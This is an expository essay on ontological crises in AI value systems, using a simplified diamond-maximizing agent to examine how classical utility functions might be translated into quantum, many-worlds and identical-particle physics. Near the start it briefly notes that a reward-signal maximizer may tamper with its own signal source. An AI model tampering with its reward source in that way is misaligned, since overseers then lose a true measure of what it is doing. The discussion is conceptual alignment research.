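# Translating preferences about classical objects into quantum and many-worlds physics

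## The old preferences, the new physics and what a translation must do

An agent may have preferences about the objects of one physical theory and then learn that a different theory describes its world better. If the new theory has no such objects, the preferences no longer determine what the agent should do. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduces the problem with an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can judge any state of the region by its atoms. Then a quantum model replaces its classical one. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the quantum model, and its basic description may not include them at all.

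A model's ontology is the set of things and states that exist according to the model. A utility function gives each state or outcome a number, which is higher for what the agent prefers. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the number of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. De Blanc's agent has a utility function on the classical ontology but beliefs about the quantum one, which he calls an ontological crisis. The agent cannot plan because its utility function accepts only states of a kind the agent no longer believes in. To plan again, it needs a translation, which is a rule that turns a utility function on the old ontology into one on the new.

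Designers could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, since a thermometer reading stays the same whatever theory explains it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the region, and the signal is only a proxy for it. An agent that maximises the signal may also tamper with whatever produces it.

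### An agent that values carbon

A goal that is easier to follow than temperature comes from Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment. *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as is physically possible, given unlimited computing power. Diamond seems to have a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Arbital's full version also counts how long the atoms stay bonded. The carbon agent, the running example from here on, is a simplified diamond maximizer whose old utility is just the number of such atoms. A gram of diamond scores about 5 × 10²², the number of carbon atoms in it, ignoring the surface. A gram of graphite, in which each atom bonds to three others, scores zero.

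The definition is incomplete. Arbital leaves the reader to decide how to measure the "amount of measure in a quantum system" that is bound, on the grounds that any crisp definition will do so long as it has no unforeseen maximum at something we would not call diamond. That is reasonable for a page mostly about other difficulties, but for an agent that has come to believe in quantum theory, much depends on how that amount is measured.

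Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes what happens without a translation, using a version of the agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Its model stores each carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. When the agent receives evidence for quantum physics, the simplest classical hypothesis that fits is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe where it thinks the computer is. It behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quantum physics but gives every quantum universe the same utility.

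A sensible agent would instead conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep counting. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Even this answer involves some judgement about values. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons does not determine whether it counts.

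A reader's comment beneath the article objects that the difficulty comes entirely from the example. The commenter argues that writing out a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamond in it looks like a dead end anyway, and that an agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same learning to find the referent under a new theory. This seems right as a point about how to build agents, but it only partly helps the carbon agent. A concept learned from ordinary lumps of carbon would probably still apply to them under quantum theory. However, the agent also has to value states that resemble no lump it has encountered.

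### Quantum theory in one example

A complete classical description of a system gives every physical quantity a definite value. No quantum description does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* explains. Quantum theory describes a system by a vector of length one, the quantum state, written ψ. Take the spin of an electron, which always comes out either "up" or "down" when someone measures it along a vertical axis. One possible state is

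$$\psi = 0.6\,|\text{up}\rangle + 0.8\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are amplitudes, which can be complex numbers. The state is a superposition, meaning a sum of states in which a quantity, here the vertical spin, has different definite values. The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their size, so a measurement of vertical spin gives "up" with probability 0.36 and "down" with probability 0.64.

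An observable is a measurable quantity. Physicists represent it with a self-adjoint operator, a type of mathematical operation on state vectors that guarantees real numbers as results. The operator for vertical spin multiplies $|\text{up}\rangle$ by +1 and $|\text{down}\rangle$ by −1. On the standard reading, a system has a definite value for an observable only if the operator just multiplies the system's state by a number, and that number is the value. The operator turns ψ into $0.6\,|\text{up}\rangle - 0.8\,|\text{down}\rangle$, which is not a multiple of ψ, so the electron has no definite vertical spin.

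A measurement along a horizontal axis shows that ψ does not merely express ignorance about whether the electron is really up or really down. The state for one horizontal result is $(|\text{up}\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. The amplitude of ψ for it is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2, or about 0.99, so the Born rule gives that result a probability of 0.98. In a batch of electrons of which 36 percent were up and 64 percent were down, only half would give that result. The probabilities differ because the two amplitudes in ψ add together before they are squared, an effect called interference.

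Now connect the electron to a machine that the carbon agent cares about. If the spin is up, a press turns a gram of graphite into diamond. If the spin is down, the press does nothing. Quantum states change over time according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and linear: whatever it does to two states separately, it does to their sum. Starting from ψ, the electron and the carbon end up in the state

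$$0.6\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{diamond}\rangle + 0.8\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle$$

This state is entangled, which means that no state of the electron combines with a state of the carbon to give it. The carbon therefore has no state vector of its own.

Nobody has ever seen a gram of carbon that looked like this. Textbook quantum mechanics therefore adds a second law of change. When a measurement takes place, the state jumps at random to one of its terms, with the probability that the Born rule assigns to it. After this collapse the gram is diamond with probability 0.36 and graphite with probability 0.64, and the carbon agent can calculate expected utility as it did before. Running the press has an expected utility of 0.36 × 5 × 10²², or 1.8 × 10²². But the textbook theory never defines "measurement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics*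 points out that instruments and observers are physical systems too. If they obey the Schrödinger equation like everything else, collapse can never happen, and a theory that also includes collapse contradicts itself.

Hugh Everett III, in doctoral work at Princeton published in 1957, proposed dropping the collapse and keeping the rest of the theory. In the Everett interpretation, also called many-worlds, both terms of the final state are real. In one, the press has made diamond and everyone nearby sees diamond; in the other, they all see graphite. (Everett himself avoided talk of worlds, which the physicist Bryce DeWitt later popularized.) In principle, an experiment could distinguish the two accounts by testing whether the electron and the carbon together were still in the entangled state. The test would find them in that state every time if there were no collapse, but in only about 54 percent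 of runs (0.36² + 0.64²) if there were. Decoherence, the suppression of interference through entanglement with the environment, makes such a test on a gram of carbon practically impossible.

Physicists do not agree on how to interpret quantum mechanics. In the most recent large survey, *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), 35.7 percent of 1,675 respondents picked the Copenhagen interpretation, described in the questionnaire as collapse upon measurement. Many-worlds came next among the named options at 11.0 percent, followed by QBism (the quantum state as an observer's own information) at 9.2 percent. "Other" and "no opinion" each drew more than 13 percent. The respondents were online volunteers, and about a fifth called themselves science enthusiasts, according to Gizmodo's *One of the Largest Physics Surveys Ever Finds No One Agrees*. A *Nature* survey of more than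 1,100 researchers, reprinted in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025), found 36 percent for Copenhagen and 15 percent for many-worlds. Only 24 percent of those researchers thought their favoured interpretation was correct; the rest considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. A 2016 poll had put many-worlds at 6 percent, but this is weak evidence of a rise, since Jedlička and coauthors argue that large swings between polls mostly reflect who answered them (cited in *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics*, 2025).

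### Where the old utility stops applying

The carbon agent's old utility function needs three things that quantum theory may not provide.

The function requires individual particles because it runs through a list of atoms and checks the neighbours of each. In quantum theory, atoms are not basic, and the state vector is not a list of separate objects, each with its own properties. A translation must identify something in the new ontology that corresponds to "this atom" before the function can count anything.

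The old preference also needs definite values. Whether an atom has four bonded neighbours depends on where nuclei and electrons are, and a quantum state need not give them definite positions. The agent can't treat superpositions as a special class of states either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an error to talk as if some states were superpositions and others were not, because any vector is a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. The state ψ above is a superposition of up and down, but it is also the state of definite spin along an axis tilted about 106 degrees from the vertical. So a translation has to specify which quantities matter before the agent can ask whether they are definite.

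The old function also needs a single outcome, because it assigns a number to one arrangement of carbon. If the Everett interpretation is right, running the press leads to both diamond and graphite, so the agent has two numbers, 5 × 10²² and 0, instead of one.

Which of these gaps remain depends on the version of quantum mechanics. A theory with real collapses would restore the single outcome, but the agent would still have to work out what in the theory corresponds to its atoms. Pilot-wave theory, in which particles have definite positions at all times, would largely close all three gaps. The Everett interpretation leaves all three open.

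*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) contains an early form of the general worry. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued that an AI that keeps improving its model of the world may discover that its goal was undefined. His example is a machine built to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven, which then learns that there are no souls. He thought the same could happen to any goal based on our present understanding. He believed the only programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined were those expressed purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy, and he saw no reason to expect such goals to be good for humans.

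Tegmark wrote that a well-defined goal would specify how all particles should be arranged. The carbon agent's goal is about particle arrangements, so it should be safe by that standard, but Tegmark set aside quantum effects, which cause the trouble here. A goal stated in physical quantities can still fail if the next theory doesn't contain them. Energy does fairly well, since quantum theory has an operator for it, although most states give it no definite value. A list of separately located atoms does worse. Still, the carbon agent is better off than the machine that counted souls. Nothing in the new physics plays the role of a soul, but chemists who accept quantum theory still talk about carbon atoms and their bonds and make correct predictions, which gives a translation something to aim at.

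### Tests for a translation

De Blanc looked for a map φ from states of the new ontology to probability distributions over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the old utility averaged over the distribution φ assigns to it. His procedure finds φ by matching the two models' predictions, but the conditions he placed on φ also make sense for other kinds of translation.

A translation should agree with the old utility wherever the old picture works. De Blanc says that φ should preserve the structure of the two ontologies exactly if it is the same in both, and approximately if it is nearly the same. For the carbon agent, $|\text{diamond}\rangle$ should get a utility of 5 × 10²², $|\text{graphite}\rangle$ should get 0, and a state very close to either one should get a utility very close to that one's.

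A translation also should not depend on arbitrary labels, so De Blanc required it to use only the structure of the models, not the names of their states. The same requirement applies to arbitrary notation in quantum theory. For example, the vectors ψ and −ψ give the same probabilities for every measurement, so they must get the same utility. A rule that counted the terms in a superposition would fail this requirement, because ψ has two terms when written with up and down and one when written along the tilted axis.

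The agent must also be able to act on the result. De Blanc's reason for wanting a translation was that the agent cannot plan without one, and a function that returned the same number for every available action would leave it no better off. This test rules out some proposals that sound natural. Suppose the agent gave full credit for a gram of diamond whenever the state contained any diamond term at all, however small its amplitude. Quantum states of ordinary matter typically have tiny amplitudes for all sorts of unlikely arrangements, so nearly every action would earn full credit, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the press to a brick. (The same rule breaks the demand for agreement, since a state almost identical to graphite would score as diamond.)

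More than one translation can pass all of these tests. If *N* is the old utility of a gram of diamond and *p* is the squared amplitude of the diamond term, the rules *pN* and *p*²*N* both give *N* when *p* is 1 and 0 when *p* is 0. Neither depends on notation, and both determine what the agent should do. But they give different utilities when *p* is between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can either run the press, with *p* = 0.36, or make a fifth of a gram of diamond for certain, which is worth 0.2*N*. An agent using *pN* values the press at 0.36*N* and runs it, while an agent using *p*²*N* values it at about 0.13*N* and makes the fifth of a gram. If the state collapses, *p* is the probability that the gram becomes diamond, so the agent has a familiar reason to use *pN*, which is then an ordinary expected utility. If both outcomes happen, the agent needs some other reason to use it.

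## Why no prediction-matching map leads back to classical states

De Blanc worked out his map φ for finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the model enters a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

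Matrices hold all of these probabilities. Each action *x* has a transition matrix $T^x$ with one column for each present state, and the column lists the probabilities of the possible next states. An output matrix $A$ does the same for sensor readings. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. The map φ is a matrix too. Its column for a new state *j* lists the probabilities of the old states *i*, so the translated utility is

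$$(U\circ\varphi)(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\varphi_{ij}$$

Many matrices have the right shape, so de Blanc needed a criterion for choosing one. He required each model to be able to simulate the other. This takes a second map, from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. To predict what action *x* does to a new state using the old model, the agent translates the state with φ, applies $T_0^x$, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The final result should be close to what $T_1^x$ gives. The same should hold with the two models exchanged, and both models should lead to similar sensor readings.

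Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when *q* gives a low probability to something that *p* makes likely. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. His procedure looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

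$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in his paper has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, so the sizes do not fit. The terms above follow his description in words.)

He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, staying put if it walks into an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple hill-climbing program, run ten times from random starting values, found several local optima. In the best one, φ sends each end to the matching end, the second cell to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It splits the middle cell almost evenly, with 0.503 going to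 the old second cell and 0.496 to the old third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

The fit is much worse in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from the second of the five cells arrives in the third. If it predicts the move by way of the old model, it assigns probability 0.283 to the third cell and 0.715 to the fourth. This mismatch does no harm, because the two models differ only on cells the agent doesn't care about. In the quantum case, the lost information can determine whether the agent gets what it wants.

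### A particle and two beam splitters

A beam splitter is a partly reflecting mirror that gives an incoming particle two ways to go. Write $|0\rangle$ for a particle on the upper path and $|1\rangle$ for one on the lower path. The splitter changes them as follows:

$$|0\rangle\to|+\rangle=\frac{|0\rangle+|1\rangle}{\sqrt2},\qquad |1\rangle\to|-\rangle=\frac{|0\rangle-|1\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

After one splitter, detectors find the particle on each path half the time. Because quantum evolution is linear, a second splitter of the same kind turns $|+\rangle$ into $(|+\rangle+|-\rangle)/\sqrt2$, which is $|0\rangle$. It turns $|-\rangle$ into $|1\rangle$. A particle that enters on the upper path and passes both splitters therefore always comes out on the upper path. In this example, a detector on that path starts the press that turns a gram of graphite into diamond, so the carbon agent wants the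 particle there.

In the agent's old ontology, the particle is always on one path or the other, so there are two old states. To match what path detectors would register, φ must agree with the Born rule:

$$\varphi(|0\rangle)=(1,0),\quad \varphi(|1\rangle)=(0,1),\quad \varphi(|+\rangle)=\varphi(|-\rangle)=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$$

The old model also needs a transition matrix *T* for a beam splitter. Translating a state and then applying *T* should give the same distribution as letting the particle through the splitter and then translating. Since $|0\rangle$ becomes $|+\rangle$, the first column of *T* must be (½, ½). Since $|1\rangle$ becomes $|-\rangle$, the second column must be the same, which leaves only

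$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

When a particle in state $|+\rangle$ goes through the second splitter, it comes out in state $|0\rangle$ and the press runs every time. The old model, however, starts from (½, ½), applies *T* and gets (½, ½) again, so the agent expects the press to run half the time.

Changing *T* would not help. The states $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ have the same translation, so any rule that starts from the translation must give the same forecast for both, but the second splitter sends them to different paths. The two states also rule out a match under de Blanc's criterion, because their columns in $\varphi^{-1}T\varphi$ are identical and their true columns are not.

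The two states differ only in the sign of the lower amplitude. More generally, the amplitudes can differ by a phase θ, as in $(|0\rangle+e^{i\theta}|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Path detectors find the particle on each path with probability 1/2 whatever θ is, but the second splitter sends it to the upper path with probability cos²(θ/2). The map φ takes all these states to the same distribution, so it discards the phase, which affects where the particle goes next.

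In *On the emergence of quantum mechanics from stochastic processes*, Doukas (2026) proves a general version. In a Markov process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Doukas measures the distance between two probability distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between them, and shows that no Markov process can increase it. Doukas then compares two runs of a two-state quantum system that oscillates steadily between its states, one starting in each state. The distance between their distributions at time *t* is |cos 2ω*t*|, where ω sets the speed of the oscillation. This distance falls from 1 to 0 and then rises again, so no Markov process on those two states can reproduce it.

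The failure disappears if something records the path at every step. With a detector between the two splitters, the particle reaches the second one as $|0\rangle$ half the time and as $|1\rangle$ half the time, and it leaves on each path half the time. Applying *T* twice gives *T* again, so the old model's predictions are now correct. *The Stochastic-Quantum Correspondence* (Barandes, 2025) shows that the gap between the true transition probabilities and those obtained by multiplying the steps equals the quantum interference term. Without the detector, interference adds ½ to the probability of the upper path and subtracts ½ from that of the lower. If the environment records the system's configuration at regular intervals, the term vanishes and the system behaves as an ordinary Markov chain. Light and air constantly record the position of a gram of carbon, so a classical model of its position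 is rarely wrong.

### What is left of the map

De Blanc's proposal needs a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. Paths do not meet this requirement, but the quantum state does, since together with the action it fixes the probabilities of what comes next. His procedure still has trouble with quantum states because they form a continuum, and he left continuous models to others.

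A small enough piece of quantum theory does fit his format. The four states $|0\rangle$, $|1\rangle$, $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, with the beam splitter as the only action, make a finite model in which every transition is certain. (A path detector changes the hidden state, which his sensors do not do, so a model with path detectors needs extra states to store the reading.) The procedure will return a best φ for this model, but the fit is very poor. Because the two columns of *T* are identical, every column of $\varphi^{-1}T\varphi$ is the same, whatever φ and φ⁻¹ are. The old model therefore gives the same forecast for all four states, although each turns into a different state. The best such forecast assigns each possibility a probability of ¼. Its divergence from the truth is two bits per state, or eight in total, the same as for blind guessing. For a move to the right in the corridor,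 the same term is about 3.8 bits over five cells.

The carbon agent can still make some use of the path-matching φ if it predicts with quantum theory instead of its old model and applies φ only when the particle reaches the press. If *N* is the utility of a gram of diamond, then U∘φ is *N* for $|0\rangle$, 0 for $|1\rangle$ and *N*/2 for both $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$. An agent with a particle in state $|+\rangle$ can work out that a second splitter would raise the value from *N*/2 to *N*, so it installs one.

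However, matching predictions no longer explains why this φ is the right one. If the agent's detectors had distinguished $|+\rangle$ from $|-\rangle$ instead of upper from lower, the same matching would have produced φ(|+⟩) = (1,0), φ(|−⟩) = (0,1) and an even split for $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. The beam splitter exchanges $|0\rangle$ with $|+\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ with $|-\rangle$, so it gives no reason to prefer either map. This φ is right because the agent's old preference was about paths, and the agent takes these detectors to register paths.

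An agent could also keep definite paths and give up the Markov property. Doukas shows that this is always possible for a finite system with a fixed starting time. In his construction, the probabilities of later configurations depend on the starting configuration and the time, not on where the system was a moment ago. Barandes proposes that quantum systems really are processes of a similar kind, always in one definite configuration, with the wave function as a mathematical tool. (Bohm's pilot-wave theory also keeps definite positions, but in it the wave guides the particles.) On such a view, the agent can still apply its old utility, but it can't plan from the present configuration alone.

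Preferences about histories raise a further problem. Many different processes give the same probabilities at each single time but differ in how they connect the configurations at different times, and Barandes leaves these connections open. An agent that values the total time atoms spend bonded can add up the single-time probabilities, but one that values atoms always staying bonded needs the probabilities of whole histories. The second agent could therefore rank its options differently under two processes that both agree with every quantum prediction.

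### Could a richer set of classical states do better?

A classical description may need more than two paths, and several theorems cover descriptions of any size. These theorems share a framework in which a system has an underlying state, λ. Preparing a quantum state produces a λ at random, from a distribution that depends on the quantum state. Each λ fixes the probability of every measurement result, and averaging these probabilities over λ must give those of the Born rule.

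Lucien Hardy proved in 2004 that such a description needs infinitely many underlying states, even for a single qubit, the simplest kind of quantum system, such as the particle on two paths. *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (Araújo Santos, 2012) gives a short proof. For any two different quantum states ψ and χ, some measurement is certain to give "yes" for ψ but not for χ. Every λ that can occur with ψ must then guarantee a "yes", while at least one λ that can occur with χ does not guarantee it. So no two quantum states have the same set of possible λs. A list of *n* underlying states has only 2ⁿ subsets, and a qubit has infinitely many quantum states, so no finite list is long enough.

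With two paths, the only non-empty subsets are {upper}, {lower} and {upper, lower}. The states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ map to {upper} and {lower}, so $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ must both map to {upper, lower}.

Hardy's theorem excludes any exact translation of a full qubit into a finite list of classical states. It doesn't exclude approximations or infinite lists, and Araújo Santos points out that the argument doesn't even show that the list must be uncountable. The possibility of an infinite list matters for the carbon agent because its classical atoms could already be in infinitely many positions. Yong (2010), in *Failure of Ontological Excess Baggage as a Criterion of the Ontic Approaches*, objects that classical theories have the same infinite excess of states, so the result does not discredit underlying states in general.

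A later result by Alberto Montina is harder to dismiss in this way. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014), a review, reports that he showed the number of parameters in an underlying state must grow exponentially with the number of systems. His bound applies when the underlying state evolves as a Markov process, as the states in de Blanc's models do. Such a state needs at least 2*N* − 2 real parameters, where *N* is the dimension of the quantum system, and a quantum state has exactly that many. For ten qubits, *N* is 1,024 and the minimum is 2,046 parameters, whereas ten yes-or-no facts are enough to describe ten classical particles that are each on one of two paths. A classical state that reproduces the quantum predictions in such a model therefore looks nothing like a list of where the particles are.

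In classical physics every quantity has a definite value, which does not depend on what else anyone measures at the same time. The Kochen–Specker theorem rules out such values for quantum systems of dimension three or more. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved it using 117 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the system is in a particular state. Araújo Santos presents a shorter proof from 1996, by Cabello, Estebaranz and García-Alcaine, which uses 18 questions about a four-dimensional system, such as a pair of spins. The questions form nine sets of four, and each question belongs to exactly two sets. Within each set the four states exclude each other and cover every possibility, so exactly one answer is "yes". Suppose every question has a fixed answer. Counting the "yes" answers set by set gives nine, but this counts every "yes" twice, so the total must be even, which is a contradiction.

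This excludes classical states that fix the answer to every measurement in advance, regardless of what else one measures alongside it. It does not exclude theories in which the answer depends on the accompanying measurement, such as a model that John Bell proposed. Nor does it apply to a single qubit, if one considers only standard measurements, or to theories that give definite values to only some quantities. Definite values for some quantities are enough for the carbon agent, because its old utility depends only on the positions of nuclei and electrons, and quantum theory allows a joint measurement of all those positions. For any one moment, the Born rule gives an ordinary probability distribution over complete arrangements of particles.

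Preferences that involve position and momentum together do not have this way out. The agent that wants to keep a region at a set temperature is an example, since it needs to know both which atoms are in the region and how fast they are moving. The nearest quantum counterpart to a classical distribution over positions *x* and momenta *p* is a function that Eugene Wigner introduced in 1932. For one particle moving along a line it is

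$$W(x,p)=\frac{1}{\pi\hbar}\int\psi^*(x+y)\,\psi(x-y)\,e^{2ipy/\hbar}\,dy$$

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Adding up *W* over all momenta gives the Born-rule probabilities for position, and adding it up over all positions gives those for momentum. But *W* can be negative. Suppose ψ(−*y*) = −ψ(*y*), as in the first excited state of a mass on a spring. At *x* = 0 and *p* = 0 the integrand is then −|ψ(*y*)|², so *W* equals −1/(πħ).

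For that excited state, *W* is negative throughout a small region around zero position and zero momentum, and its total over the region is about −0.21. Suppose an agent's old utility was 1 if a particle was in this region and 0 otherwise. If the agent used *W* as its distribution over old states, it would assign the excited state a utility of about −0.21, although no classical state had a utility below zero.

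*W* cannot be the kind of translation de Blanc wanted, because it has negative values and the entries of φ must be probabilities. *W* is also the only function that gives the right probabilities for position, for momentum and for every weighted sum of the two, so when it has negative values, no true probability distribution can match them all. If an agent needs only the position and momentum probabilities to be right separately, many distributions work. The simplest multiplies the two probabilities. These distributions disagree about how often a particle is both in a given place and moving slowly, so the temperature agent would need some other reason to choose one. A utility that depends only on position, or that adds a term for position to a term for momentum, does not need a joint distribution.

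### An agent that keeps its classical ontology

Arbital uses the name AIXI-atomic for the agent that can consider only universes of classical atoms, and so ends up believing that a classical computer is simulating quantum physics to produce its camera data. Its hypotheses are programs of limited length and running time that simulate such universes. In each simulated universe, the agent knows where its computer is, and a fixed rule converts the light reaching its camera into predicted camera data. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates on what the camera shows.

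Suppose the camera is pointed at the two beam splitters. Its data don't fit any universe in which the particle takes one path or the other with fixed odds at each splitter. But a universe that contains a classical computer can fit the data, because the computer can store both amplitudes, with their signs, and add them before squaring. Montina's result doesn't rule this out. Storing the full list of amplitudes takes memory that grows exponentially with the number of particles, but a short program can fill a very large memory.

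In one sense this is the prediction-matching map that the beam splitters seemed to rule out, since each quantum state corresponds to a classical state and the predictions are correct. But the classical state that corresponds to a gram of diamond is a pattern in the computer's memory. Changing $|\text{graphite}\rangle$ to $|\text{diamond}\rangle$ changes that pattern, but it need not change the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others in the computer's universe. The translated utility can then be the same for both states, which fails the basic test that a translation should agree with the old utility where the old picture worked.

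AIXI-atomic would run the press only if it expected this to lead to more diamond outside the simulation. Arbital says only that it is not obvious what the agent would do instead. A programmer who knows quantum mechanics could avoid this failure by giving the agent quantum hypotheses from the start. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, as Arbital notes, and a later discovery could put a quantum agent in the same position. An agent that accepts quantum hypotheses still has to find the carbon atoms in them before it can count them.

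## Counting carbon atoms when particles have no identity

The carbon agent's old utility function relies on a list of atoms in which each atom keeps its label even if it swaps places with an exact duplicate. Quantum theory has no such list for particles of the same kind, such as two electrons or two carbon-12 atoms. But the theory can still express how many particles there are, which is most of what the carbon agent needs.

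### Two particles in two boxes

Suppose two particles of the same kind can each be in a left box or a right box. Classical physics allows four arrangements: both left, both right, particle 1 left with particle 2 right, and the reverse. If all four are equally likely, the chance of one particle in each box is 1/2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains how quantum particles differ from classical ones. Quantum particles are either bosons or fermions. Two bosons in two boxes have three possible arrangements (both left, both right, one in each), and the chance of one in each box is 1/3. Two fermions can only be arranged with one in each box, because they cannot share a state. Electrons, protons and neutrons are fermions, but they also have spin, so two electrons with opposite spins can share a box. The count of one arrangement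 therefore applies only when spin makes no difference. A carbon-12 atom is a boson because it consists of an even number of fermions (18).

These numbers follow from a rule about labels. Write $|L\rangle_1|R\rangle_2$ for particle 1 on the left and particle 2 on the right. Two particles of different kinds can be in any sum of the four products of this type. For particles of the same kind, swapping the labels must leave the state unchanged (bosons) or reverse its sign (fermions). Three independent states pass the test for bosons:

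$$|L\rangle_1|L\rangle_2,\qquad |R\rangle_1|R\rangle_2,\qquad \frac{|L\rangle_1|R\rangle_2+|R\rangle_1|L\rangle_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Only one passes it for fermions:

$$\frac{|L\rangle_1|R\rangle_2-|R\rangle_1|L\rangle_2}{\sqrt2}$$

With three or more particles, the mathematics also permits other symmetry types, known as parastatistics. *Invariance under quantum permutations rules out parastatistics* (2025) considers swaps that can differ between terms of a superposition. If parastatistical particles obeyed this wider symmetry, they could never interact or become entangled with anything outside their own system, so matter could not be built from them.

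An agent that wants as many particles as possible in the left box loses nothing under the new rule. Let $P_L$ be the operator that gives 1 for a particle on the left and 0 for one on the right, and let $I$ be the operator that leaves a particle alone. The number on the left is

$$N_L=P_L\otimes I+I\otimes P_L$$

This gives 2 when both particles are on the left, 0 when both are on the right, and 1 for either state with one particle in each box. These values match the classical count.

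Suppose an agent cares about one particular atom, perhaps because it was once part of a famous diamond. If the agent calls it atom 1 and wants it on the left, the obvious operator is $P_L\otimes I$. Applied to either of the states with one particle in each box, this operator produces a multiple of $|L\rangle_1|R\rangle_2$, which is not a permitted state. Dieks and Lubberdink (2019) explain in *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects* that every observable must therefore treat the labels alike. The agent could average its operator over the two labellings, but the average is just $N_L/2$. If it did this for every carbon atom in the universe, its attachment to one atom would become a very weak preference about the total number on the left. No other rule would preserve the original preference, because the two classical arrangements that it ranks differently correspond to the same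 quantum state.

### Are quantum particles individuals?

Many of the founders of quantum theory concluded that particles of the same kind are not individuals. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote that one cannot "demand an alibi of an electron". Philosophers call this position the Received View, and Steven French and Décio Krause have developed it most fully. Ordinary set theory assumes that the members of a set are distinct objects, so Krause and others devised quasi-sets, whose members need not be identical to or different from one another. A quasi-set can have five members even though nobody could order them from first to fifth.

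This conclusion doesn't follow from the statistics alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a state that is unchanged when particles are swapped stays that way over time, and a state that changes sign under swaps also keeps that property. The particles could therefore be individuals that never enter some of the arrangements available to classical particles. Simon Saunders proposed a physical basis for counting them as distinct. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which each has the opposite spin to the other, although neither has a definite spin of its own. Nothing can have the opposite spin to itself, so there must be two electrons. Saunders calls such objects weakly discernible, and F. A. Muller and Michael Seevinck extended the argument to bosons.

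Critics reply that a relation between two things presupposes that there are two. Dieks and Lubberdink add that the relation holds between two labels in the mathematics, and shows something about particles only if each label already stands for one. Even if the argument works, it helps an agent attached to one atom very little, because it would establish that there are two atoms without giving the agent any way to pick one out.

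Dieks and Lubberdink instead deny that the labels stand for particles. If they did, all electrons would have the same state and be equally present wherever there are electrons, so nobody could talk about the electrons in their own body. On their view, particles correspond to the one-particle states that appear in the total state. The fermion state above then describes one particle on the left and another on the right, and "the atom in the left box" refers to something again.

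This way of finding particles is not unique. Let $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ be the sum and difference of $|L\rangle$ and $|R\rangle$, divided by √2, as for the beam splitter. Apart from an overall sign, the fermion state is equal to

$$\frac{|+\rangle_1|-\rangle_2-|-\rangle_1|+\rangle_2}{\sqrt2}$$

so it describes a particle in $|+\rangle$ and another in $|-\rangle$ just as well. Dieks and Lubberdink suggest treating position as special, or letting interactions with an outside system select the relevant property. The total number is two either way, and the number on the left is exactly one.

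Recent work has not ended the dispute. Goyal (2026), in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, argues that electrons in separate traps are actual parts of a system, while the two electrons in a helium atom exist only potentially until something removes them from the atom. *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025) argues against both the Received View and its main alternative. Arroyo and Arenhart, in *Quantum ontology de-naturalized*, doubt that physics could settle the question, because they think a theory can supply a list of what exists but not the general category those things belong to.

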